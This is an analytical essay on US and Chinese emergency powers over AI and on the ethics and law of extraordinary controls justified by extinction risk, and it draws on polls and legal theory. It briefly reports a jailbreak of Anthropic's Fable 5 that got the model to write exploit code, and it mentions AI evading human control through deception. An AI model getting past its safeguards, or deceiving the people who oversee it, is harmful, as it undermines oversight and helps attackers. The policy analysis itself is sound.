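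Within government, the use of threat-based or risk-based language varied by institution. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32 percent of all codings and "militarization" 1.60 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body to the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34 percent and "militarization" 10.67 percent, and the report referred to China 696 times. The study suggests that a body's mandate shapes its language, since defense institutions look for enemies and administrative ones look for things to manage. It leaves open whether the president's party also explains the difference. Most threat-based texts dated from Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but some of Trump's orders from that term read more like risk management.

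Two texts used neither logic. In one, a 2024 State Department statement, officials discussed AI without securitizing it, naming no enemy and nothing in need of protection.

Most of the scientists and technical organizations spoke for humanity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which issued statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, described "catastrophic or even existential risks" but wanted governments to handle them through international governance, without extraordinary measures. The study classifies the 2023 extinction statement as threat logic instead, because it ranks AI with nuclear war. But the statement is only one sentence long and proposes no measures, so a reader could reasonably call it risk logic too.

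Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favor risk management and, in the long run, ordinary politics. They argue that threat language sustains a constant sense of crisis, while risk language leaves more room for cooperation between countries, though it can also make insecurity seem permanent. In their view, requiring developers to report their training and test results needs no securitization, since drug companies and aircraft makers follow similar rules. A system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI model above a certain capability probably would need it.

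The study uses government documents chosen because they dealt explicitly with AI as a matter of security or risk, so it can't show how common such language is in American politics. The counts also give more weight to long documents, so a report with hundreds of references to China can outweigh many short statements. All the texts date from before Trump's second term and the slowdown debate of 2026, and the paper doesn't mention a second person coding them independently. The preference for risk management comes from theory, because word counts can't show which language leads to better policy. Both authors work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research.

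The study also covers only speakers. Whether anyone believed them is a separate matter, and most of the evidence on it comes from polls.

### How far the public agrees

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned, and 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. People could say they were concerned under that wording even if they thought the threat was unlikely. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. So fewer people put the danger Christiano describes first than the combined figure of 73 percent suggests.

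In the same poll, support shrinks as the measure gets stronger, or at least less ordinary. Some 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, an ordinary form of regulation, even if that slowed development. When the pollsters offered four positions on pace, 47 percent chose slowing down, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The public has accepted the claim of danger far more widely than it has accepted an exceptional response.

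When pollsters set caution against competition with China, caution wins:

- In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said so about competing with China, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report.
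- Balara (2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to manage potential risks, and two in ten favored rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.
- In April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

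The wording of these questions probably raises support for caution. Few people will tell an interviewer they oppose being careful, and none of the questions asked respondents what they would give up if China did pull ahead. Still, the result holds across pollsters with different politics, including Fox News.

Views on AI risk differ more by party than they used to. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. If this continues, each party may come to see a different threat to survival.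 Congress would then find it even harder to override a president, whether to impose an AI measure or to end one.

The enabling audience, whose agreement can turn a claim into law, has so far sided with the adversary claim. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the safety warnings as overblown or self-serving, and that Congress is divided and inactive. But in the October poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

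### The critics' case

Many critics think the extinction claim serves the people who make it. A company that warns its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. Strict rules can help large companies too, because they can afford lawyers and safety teams that small competitors cannot. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies, compared the alliance of worried researchers and AI executives to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition. Sincere campaigners against alcohol and the smugglers who profited from the ban had wanted the same law.

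This explains a chief executive's signature much better than it explains Robock's or Hinton's. Robock has no AI company, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The slowdown that Amodei proposed would restrain his own company, although a coordinated slowdown would also tend to keep today's leading companies ahead. The public doesn't seem to be relying on the companies' word either. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many of those who worry about human survival must also distrust the executives who warn about it.

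A second group of critics thinks that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already happening. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument in 2023 in reply to an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest AI models. They wanted regulators to deal with exploited workers, the taking of creators' data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms, or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, and people worried more about present harms throughout.

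That is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument. But the experiments measured what people worry about shortly after reading headlines, not whether they support emergency measures, or whether a legislature with a few weeks for AI would work on superintelligence and leave out workers. Sanders raised jobs, privacy and extinction in the same speech, which suggests that politicians can talk about all three, though the drafters of a bill may have to choose among them.

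Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has long used the word "technopanic" for public fears of new technology that go far beyond the evidence and lead politicians to demand precautionary rules. Comic books and video games both caused alarms that now look silly. These false alarms are a fair reason to ask for better evidence, but they are weak evidence about AI. The loudest warnings about comic books, unlike some about AI, did not come from the people making them, and some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, did warrant alarm. Jeff Caruso, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2024 that nobody should call AI an existential threat, still wanted regulation of its "real risks".

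None of these criticisms shows that the danger is small. People who sell flood insurance profit from flood warnings, but that doesn't affect whether the river floods. A speaker's interests do matter when outsiders have to rely on that speaker's word, as they often must with AI systems that a company has not released. It is then sensible to ask for evidence that independent people can inspect, and to be suspicious of remedies that favor the person proposing them. The same applies to the adversary claim. Chip makers, defense contractors and Aschenbrenner's investment firm could all gain from a race with China, but that is not evidence of how close China is to winning it.

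## Emergency powers already used on AI, and which have ended

Three months before Trump played down the dangers of AI to reporters, his Commerce Department forced two new AI models off the market. That was the harshest of several cases in which a government has used an emergency power on AI, or used an ordinary power as if there were an emergency. Two of the American measures have ended, and the executive branch ended both without a vote in Congress or a court ruling.

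### Reports on large training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI safety, on 30 October 2023. Part of it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on military manufacturing. The Act lets the government put its own orders at the front of a factory's queue, help pay for new production, and demand information from companies in industries that matter to national defense. Biden's order used only the last of these powers. The president doesn't have to declare an emergency first, but Congress must renew most of the Act periodically.

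Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what testers found when they tried to elicit dangerous behavior. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their clusters too.

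The order defined the models of concern as ones that could seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last example is close to the takeover that Christiano describes, though the order doesn't mention extinction.

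The burden was light for an emergency-style measure, because a company that had filed its report could train and release any model. Opponents still objected that Biden was stretching a law about wartime production. Trump campaigned on repealing the order and revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule for quarterly reports four months earlier but had not finalized it.

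The reporting duty ended after less than fifteen months because the presidency changed hands, although nobody had shown that the danger had passed. The voluntary side of the same policy lasted longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) cites nearly two years of such work with the government.

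Biden's order also relied on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which President Obama had declared in April 2015 in Executive Order 13694. Biden used it to have the Commerce Department draft a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models on their machines. The department proposed the rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when Trump revoked Biden's order. The cyber emergency is still in effect, and Trump renewed it in March 2026. A president could therefore order such a rule again without declaring a new emergency.

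### Investment in Chinese AI

The cyber emergency rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat freeze property and forbid transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. On 9 August 2023 Biden used the same law to declare an emergency over American investment in sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", a list containing only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. He argued in Executive Order 14105 that American investors bring expertise and contacts as well as money, and that these could help China's armed forces and intelligence services with advanced chips, quantum technology and AI.

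The Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They bar Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes, or that develop any AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations. For some smaller systems, investors only have to notify the Treasury.

Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order but kept his emergency order limiting certain US investments in China, and renewed the emergency in 2025. That December Congress put a similar program into the annual defense law, so the limits no longer depend on an emergency alone. This is a fairly open case of normalization, since members of Congress had argued about such limits for years before voting for them. Few people expected the rivalry with China to end within a year, so a twelve-month emergency was an odd basis for the rules.

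### Electricity for data centers

On 20 January 2025, the day he revoked Biden's order, Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156. He said a shortage of affordable and reliable energy left the country exposed to hostile foreign powers. The next day, while announcing a huge data center project with OpenAI, he said he would use emergency declarations to support it.

The emergency affects AI mainly through the power supply. In April 2025 the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures that cut the environmental review of many energy projects to 14 days, or 28 for the most complex. Trump's definition of energy covered oil, gas, coal, uranium and hydropower but left out wind and solar. That omission is hard to reconcile with a shortage, since wind and solar farms can also power data centers.

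The same month, Trump issued another order, in which he blamed rising electricity demand partly on AI data centers and told the Energy Department to make more use of a 1935 power to keep generators running. Under that power, the energy secretary decides whether there is an emergency. In May 2025, eight days before the owner of a Michigan coal plant was due to close it, Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay open. The order lasted 90 days, but that limit does little if the same official can issue the order again, as Wright did in August and November.

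Trump has not revoked the energy emergency. Data centers take years to build and then need power for decades, so their demand for electricity provides no natural end date for the emergency.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending their systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that immediately required it to have a license before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model.

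The department acted under its authority over exports, which covers goods, software and technical knowledge. From 2001 to 2018, presidents kept most of these export rules in force by renewing a national emergency each year under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, because Congress had let the earlier statute expire. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 then gave the rules a permanent basis in ordinary law, so no one had to declare an emergency in June 2026.

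The tool was an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a license for something. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

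The letter contained no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. The source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the test, its own weaker models and those of competitors found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. The company had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

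The government has published much less. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said Anthropic had refused to withdraw a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had first raised the matter with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments all review applications for ordinary export licenses.

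The legal basis was new and in places weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used either ground to impose a license requirement covering every foreigner in the world.

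It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A user in Canada who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never receives the model. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules, and a bill to cover it was still before Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the government's best reply, that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. But under the existing rules, the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to make access an export. A company may give foreigners in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct the controlled source code from it.

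The government would have faced more limits under the emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars controls on "informational materials". A model's answers arguably fall within that exception. The Export Control Reform Act has no such exception, although Commerce Department regulations exempt some published software. A declaration of emergency over Fable would also have been public, whereas people saw the department's letter only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June.

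On 18 June, members of the House wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that his letter raised "important questions for the broader U.S. AI ecosystem" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The controls ended before any court ruled on their legality, and a judge may see less reason to decide now that Fable is back in use.

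On 26 June Lutnick exempted trusted organizations and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick credits Anthropic with agreeing to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for current and "future models". He reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company fell short. The controls receded in the sense that an official decided to end them, but commitments with no end date replaced them, and those commitments cover models that did not yet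 exist.

### A review that companies volunteer for

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It did not declare an emergency or invoke an emergency statute. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The order has no expiry date.

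OpenAI was soon in a similar position to Anthropic's. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked for this. Altman called it bad news. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had received no public order, and nobody had claimed a legal power to stop the release.

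*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished the detailed framework for these reviews by the order's deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. On 4 August officials went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), only companies at the meeting would get the details, and the reviews would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. The White House had not put any one official in charge, and attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the text.

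*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked in September for the framework to be published. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still secret on 13 October, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

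By then AI companies had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, on 29 September, promising stronger internal controls and reviews of their models. Trump next announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence (Xinhua, *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts*, 2026). Michael is one of its leaders and handles the government's relations with the AI companies.

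### Why an unwritten power is hard to end

Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the October one, argues that the administration now licenses advanced models without a law. The center is a liberal policy group critical of Trump, but some of its best evidence comes from administration officials. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't. In October an interviewer asked Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and he said they were.

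Trump could end Biden's reporting rule with one signature because the rule was a published text with a known scope. He could revoke his own order of 2 June just as easily, but that would not necessarily end the reviews. Companies would still remember June 2026, the Commerce Department could still send letters, and a cautious company might keep handing over its models to stay on good terms with the government.

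The people who normally end a power have few ways to do so here. If the president declares a national emergency, the National Emergencies Act lets Congress force a vote on it, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. A request to a company has no such expiry date. Members of Congress can't easily amend a document they haven't read. A company that objects has no order to challenge in court, and the text of 2 June specifically creates no right enforceable against the government. The large companies may not want to object, since they have read the rules and most of their smaller competitors have not.

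Some of the secrecy is defensible, because publishing the hacking test could show attackers what to look for, and developers might train their models to score just below the threshold. These risks don't explain why officials would also withhold the list of participants, the grounds for delaying a release or how to leave the program. A voluntary program can fade quickly if the agencies lose interest. The Congressional Research Service notes that this one depends on existing budgets and could miss important models if developers decline to take part.

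Anthropic, the company that had suffered most from the June action, still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner also accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. He mentions the proposed AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt to address some of these issues.

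*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, describes the June measures as a further step in the securitization of advanced AI that moves decisions about access out of open politics. The measures fit Bigo's account of security as official routine better than Wæver's account of it as speech that persuades an audience, because Lutnick needed only to sign a letter and didn't have to convince the public or Congress that Fable was dangerous.

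### China's emergency plans

China has instead added AI to the emergency system it already uses for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. Its Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides emergency response into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Officials grade most kinds of incident on four levels of severity, which determine which level of government takes charge, and color-code warnings from blue to red.

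In February 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI safety among the risks it covers, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. Two months later Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China should build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable". The prevention and warning phases for advanced AI were still under development in late 2025, so the examples here are only illustrations. Prevention might mean testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, and a warning might go out when a test result crossed a set threshold. Response could mean cutting off access to the model, and recovery might include an investigation and a repaired version.

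China can use this system without declaring a constitutional state of emergency, which it did not do even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The law requires governments to stop emergency measures once they have controlled or removed the threat, but it sets no date, and the government that imposed a measure also judges whether the threat is over. The plan itself is permanent, but a particular order issued under it, such as a ban on one model, could be lifted.

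### What governments gave as the reason

None of these measures rests on a claim that AI could cause human extinction. American officials mostly cited cyberattacks or foreign rivals. In June 2026 they cited both, because they feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services would use Fable to hack. The closest an official came to talking about human survival was on 30 June, the day the controls ended, when CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

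The stated reason for the June controls probably affected how they ended. A jailbreak is a specific fault, so Anthropic could fix it and Lutnick could point to the fix. If he had acted because Fable might one day help cause human extinction, no filter would have settled the matter, and it is hard to think what else Anthropic could have shown him after 18 days to get its models back.

| Measure | Legal authority | Start | Status | Stated ground |
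|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs (E.O. 14110) | Defense Production Act | October 2023 | Ended: Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Cyberattack, with weapons and loss of human control |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers (E.O. 14110, using the emergency in E.O. 13694) | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Emergency 2015, AI provision 2023 | AI provision revoked in January 2025; emergency renewed in March 2026 | Cyberattack |
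| Limits on investment in Chinese AI (E.O. 14105) | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | August 2023 | Renewed in 2025; Congress enacted a similar program that December | Foreign rivalry |
| Energy emergency, as used for data centers (E.O. 14156) | National Emergencies Act, with older energy laws | January 2025 | Not revoked | Energy shortage, with foreign rivalry second |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act | 12 June 2026 | Ended on 30 June 2026; Anthropic's commitments remain | Cyberattack and foreign rivalry |
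| Review of models before release (E.O. 14409) | No emergency statute; voluntary | 2 June 2026 | No end date; framework unpublished in mid-October 2026 | Cyberattack |
| AI in China's emergency plans | Emergency Response Law | February 2025 | Permanent plan | Public safety, with none of the three as the main ground |

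## When a risk of catastrophe justifies extraordinary controls

A government justifying controls on AI by the risk of human extinction would probably start from expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected loss of eight million lives, about as many as die on the world's roads in seven years. The loss is far larger if it includes people who would otherwise be born later. This reasoning implies that a government should spend a great deal of money and accept substantial limits on liberty to reduce the risk even slightly.

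Many experts put the odds well above one in a thousand. An essay in the magazine New Humanist (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert saw a 5 percent chance that superintelligence, if people built it, would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity within a century. Hinton puts the risk at 10 percent within 30 years unless governments regulate AI strongly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought an asteroid strike was more likely than such a catastrophe. The argument holds despite much of this disagreement, because the expected loss would still be enormous if the probability were ten times lower.

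Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to regulate AI. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. They consider the precautionary principle a general principle of international law, but acknowledge that lawyers still dispute its exact content. Even if they are right, a duty to reduce the risk doesn't settle what a government may do or for how long.

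### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a version of the argument that doesn't require a probability. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) argues that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. People sometimes underestimate the value of avoiding a catastrophic loss, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and regulators may be unable to estimate the odds.

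Economists call the inability to assign probabilities to outcomes Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, shows that regulators can sometimes make sound decisions despite it. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worth adopting because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. But this method gives no answer when a technology's harms might range from nothing to extinction and its benefits from nothing to trillions of dollars.

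For such cases some theorists recommend maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would do well to choose B. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suited only situations in which the odds are unknown, the chooser cares little for gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options have possible outcomes that hardly anyone could accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible.

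AI fits Rawls's conditions for maximin on unknown odds and unacceptable outcomes, but not his condition that people care little about further gains. People care a great deal about what advanced AI might bring, such as cures for diseases, and Bostrom told New Humanist that superintelligence is "the big unlock" for any really great future. Sunstein warns that maximin has serious problems when avoiding the worst case would impose high costs, give up large benefits or create new risks of unknown size. A control strong enough to stop everyone on Earth from building superintelligence might do all three. Its worst case is a government that nobody can ever remove, and if that is as bad as the danger it prevents, maximin gives no reason to prefer the control.

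Sunstein's principle can apply to a threat that isn't yet visible, because it doesn't require any harm to have begun. It is harder to apply to a disputed threat. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible is meant to rule out fantasies, but people disagree about whether the threat from AI is credible.

In a companion paper, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argued that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock similarly recommend that governments put AI expertise, reporting rules, whistleblower protections and testing capacity in place now, at negligible cost to companies, and wait to impose stronger controls until the need is clear. This is much easier to defend than a ban, since little is lost if the threat turns out to be imaginary. But the option is useless unless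 governments have some power to act on it, and a future government could misuse that power.

### Bostrom's argument for acting before the danger appears

Bostrom goes furthest in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

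Bostrom asks readers to suppose that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. The secret would eventually get out, and a few people would use it. After several cities had burned, governments might ban glass, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning the materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order break down altogether.

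His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, he argues, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that nearly everyone abhors, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. This is well short of extinction, but he thinks losses on that scale could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

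If individuals could easily cause such destruction, states would need to intercept anyone who began to prepare it. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the feeds and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can send a drone or the police. Waiting for a black ball to appear before building this system could be too late, because it would take many years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead.

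A government could build a surveillance system early and keep it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would mean "turnkey totalitarianism", available to anyone who wanted to use it. He suggests that this risk might be worth accepting, and that building the system carefully in calm times could even reduce the risk by preventing a worse system from being built in a panic. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance. He treats his hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance.

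If a danger may come without warning, the lack of any warning can't count against preparing for it. A government could therefore use the argument to defend the Panopticon indefinitely without ever having to show that a black ball exists.

How well the argument fits AI depends on the danger. Watching everyone might make sense if AI let individuals create a plague. If the fear is that a company will lose control of its own model, a government only has to watch the few companies with enough computing power. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10^24 operations outside a single international project, plus a "kill switch" that would let officials halt development or withdraw a model. Biden's order only required companies to report training, and only above a level 100 times higher. Like Bostrom, Miotti argues that governments can't wait until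 the risk is imminent.

### Floyd's tests

Rita Floyd designed her theory of just securitization to reduce the number of emergencies and the damage they do. As she explains in *Symposium introduction*, a summary of her book *The Morality of Security*, she adapted it from the just war tradition. Emergency measures are permissible only if they meet five conditions:

- An objective threat endangers the survival or essential character of something, with "a sufficiently high probability".
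- The thing in danger deserves protection because of what it does for basic human needs, or because it consists of human beings.
- The people who act sincerely intend to protect it.
- The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
- Emergency measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

Officials must then aim the measures only at that threat, cause as little harm as they can, and respect certain human rights. When the threat is over, they have a moral duty to end the measures, ideally at once and in public.

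Floyd judges by the available evidence, so controls can be justified before the harm starts. But she requires a "sufficiently high" probability without giving a figure, so two people who put the risk from AI at 0.1 percent and 10 percent could apply her test honestly and reach opposite answers. Weighing good against harm also restrains very little when the good is the survival of humanity. One of her rules on conduct sets a better limit by requiring that the measures do less harm to the thing protected than giving them up would. A control meant to protect humanity also endangers it if the control could lead to worldwide tyranny.

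For Floyd, permission to use emergency measures doesn't create a duty to use them. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* (2024) she argues that the duty usually arises only after less harmful options have failed. She makes an exception when the evidence already shows that they would fail, as when a state under missile attack has no time for diplomacy. Nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone, but smaller failures would be informative, such as companies breaking their voluntary commitments or engineers losing control of a model for a few hours. A government that could point to several of these would have a much stronger case for emergency measures.

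The criminologist Ian Loader objected that officials in a crisis won't stop to apply tests like these. Floyd replied that in 2020 two weeks passed between the British government first telling people with symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown taking legal effect. People have already had years to argue about AI.

A harder problem, raised by the legal scholar Fiona de Londras, is that Floyd's theory covers only exceptional measures, while emergencies can also lead to permanent ones. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to make permanent changes to its criminal law. Floyd accepted the point. A standing worldwide cap on computing power would also be permanent by design, so her tests might not apply to it at all.

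### What human-rights law allows

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most countries have joined, lets a state suspend some rights in a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation". The state must proclaim the emergency officially and go no further than the situation strictly requires. It must also notify the other parties when it suspends rights and when it restores them. It may never suspend certain rights, including the right to life and freedom from torture and slavery.

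Legal experts drew up the Siracusa Principles at a meeting in Sicily in 1984. The principles are not binding, but lawyers use them widely to interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under them, a government that suspends rights in an emergency must show that the danger is actual or imminent and that ordinary measures would not be enough. It may not act "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". Its measures must be no more severe than strictly necessary and last no longer than they have to. The principles set no fixed time limit, but they call for prompt and periodic review by the legislature.

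Extinction would clearly threaten the life of the nation, so the risk is grave enough to meet Article 4's test. But superintelligence is only a potential danger until someone is close to building it, and by then, on Bostrom's argument, it may be too late to act. The experts at Siracusa had good reason to require an actual or imminent danger, since many governments have invented or exaggerated threats to lock up opponents.

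The rule would not block many AI controls, because they don't suspend any right in the treaty. The treaty protects individuals, not companies, and a limit on the size of training runs doesn't imprison anyone or put their home under surveillance. Researchers might claim that such a limit restricts their freedom of expression, but the treaty permits necessary restrictions on that freedom for national security. A government can therefore regulate AI developers over a disputed, distant threat without invoking Article 4, although Bostrom's Panopticon would be very hard to justify without it.

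The leading British case on who decides that an emergency exists concerned detainees at Belmarsh prison in London. After the September 2001 attacks, Parliament let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge if the government couldn't deport them. To do this, Britain suspended part of the European Convention on Human Rights, whose emergency clause closely resembles Article 4. In December 2004 the Law Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the government by eight to one.

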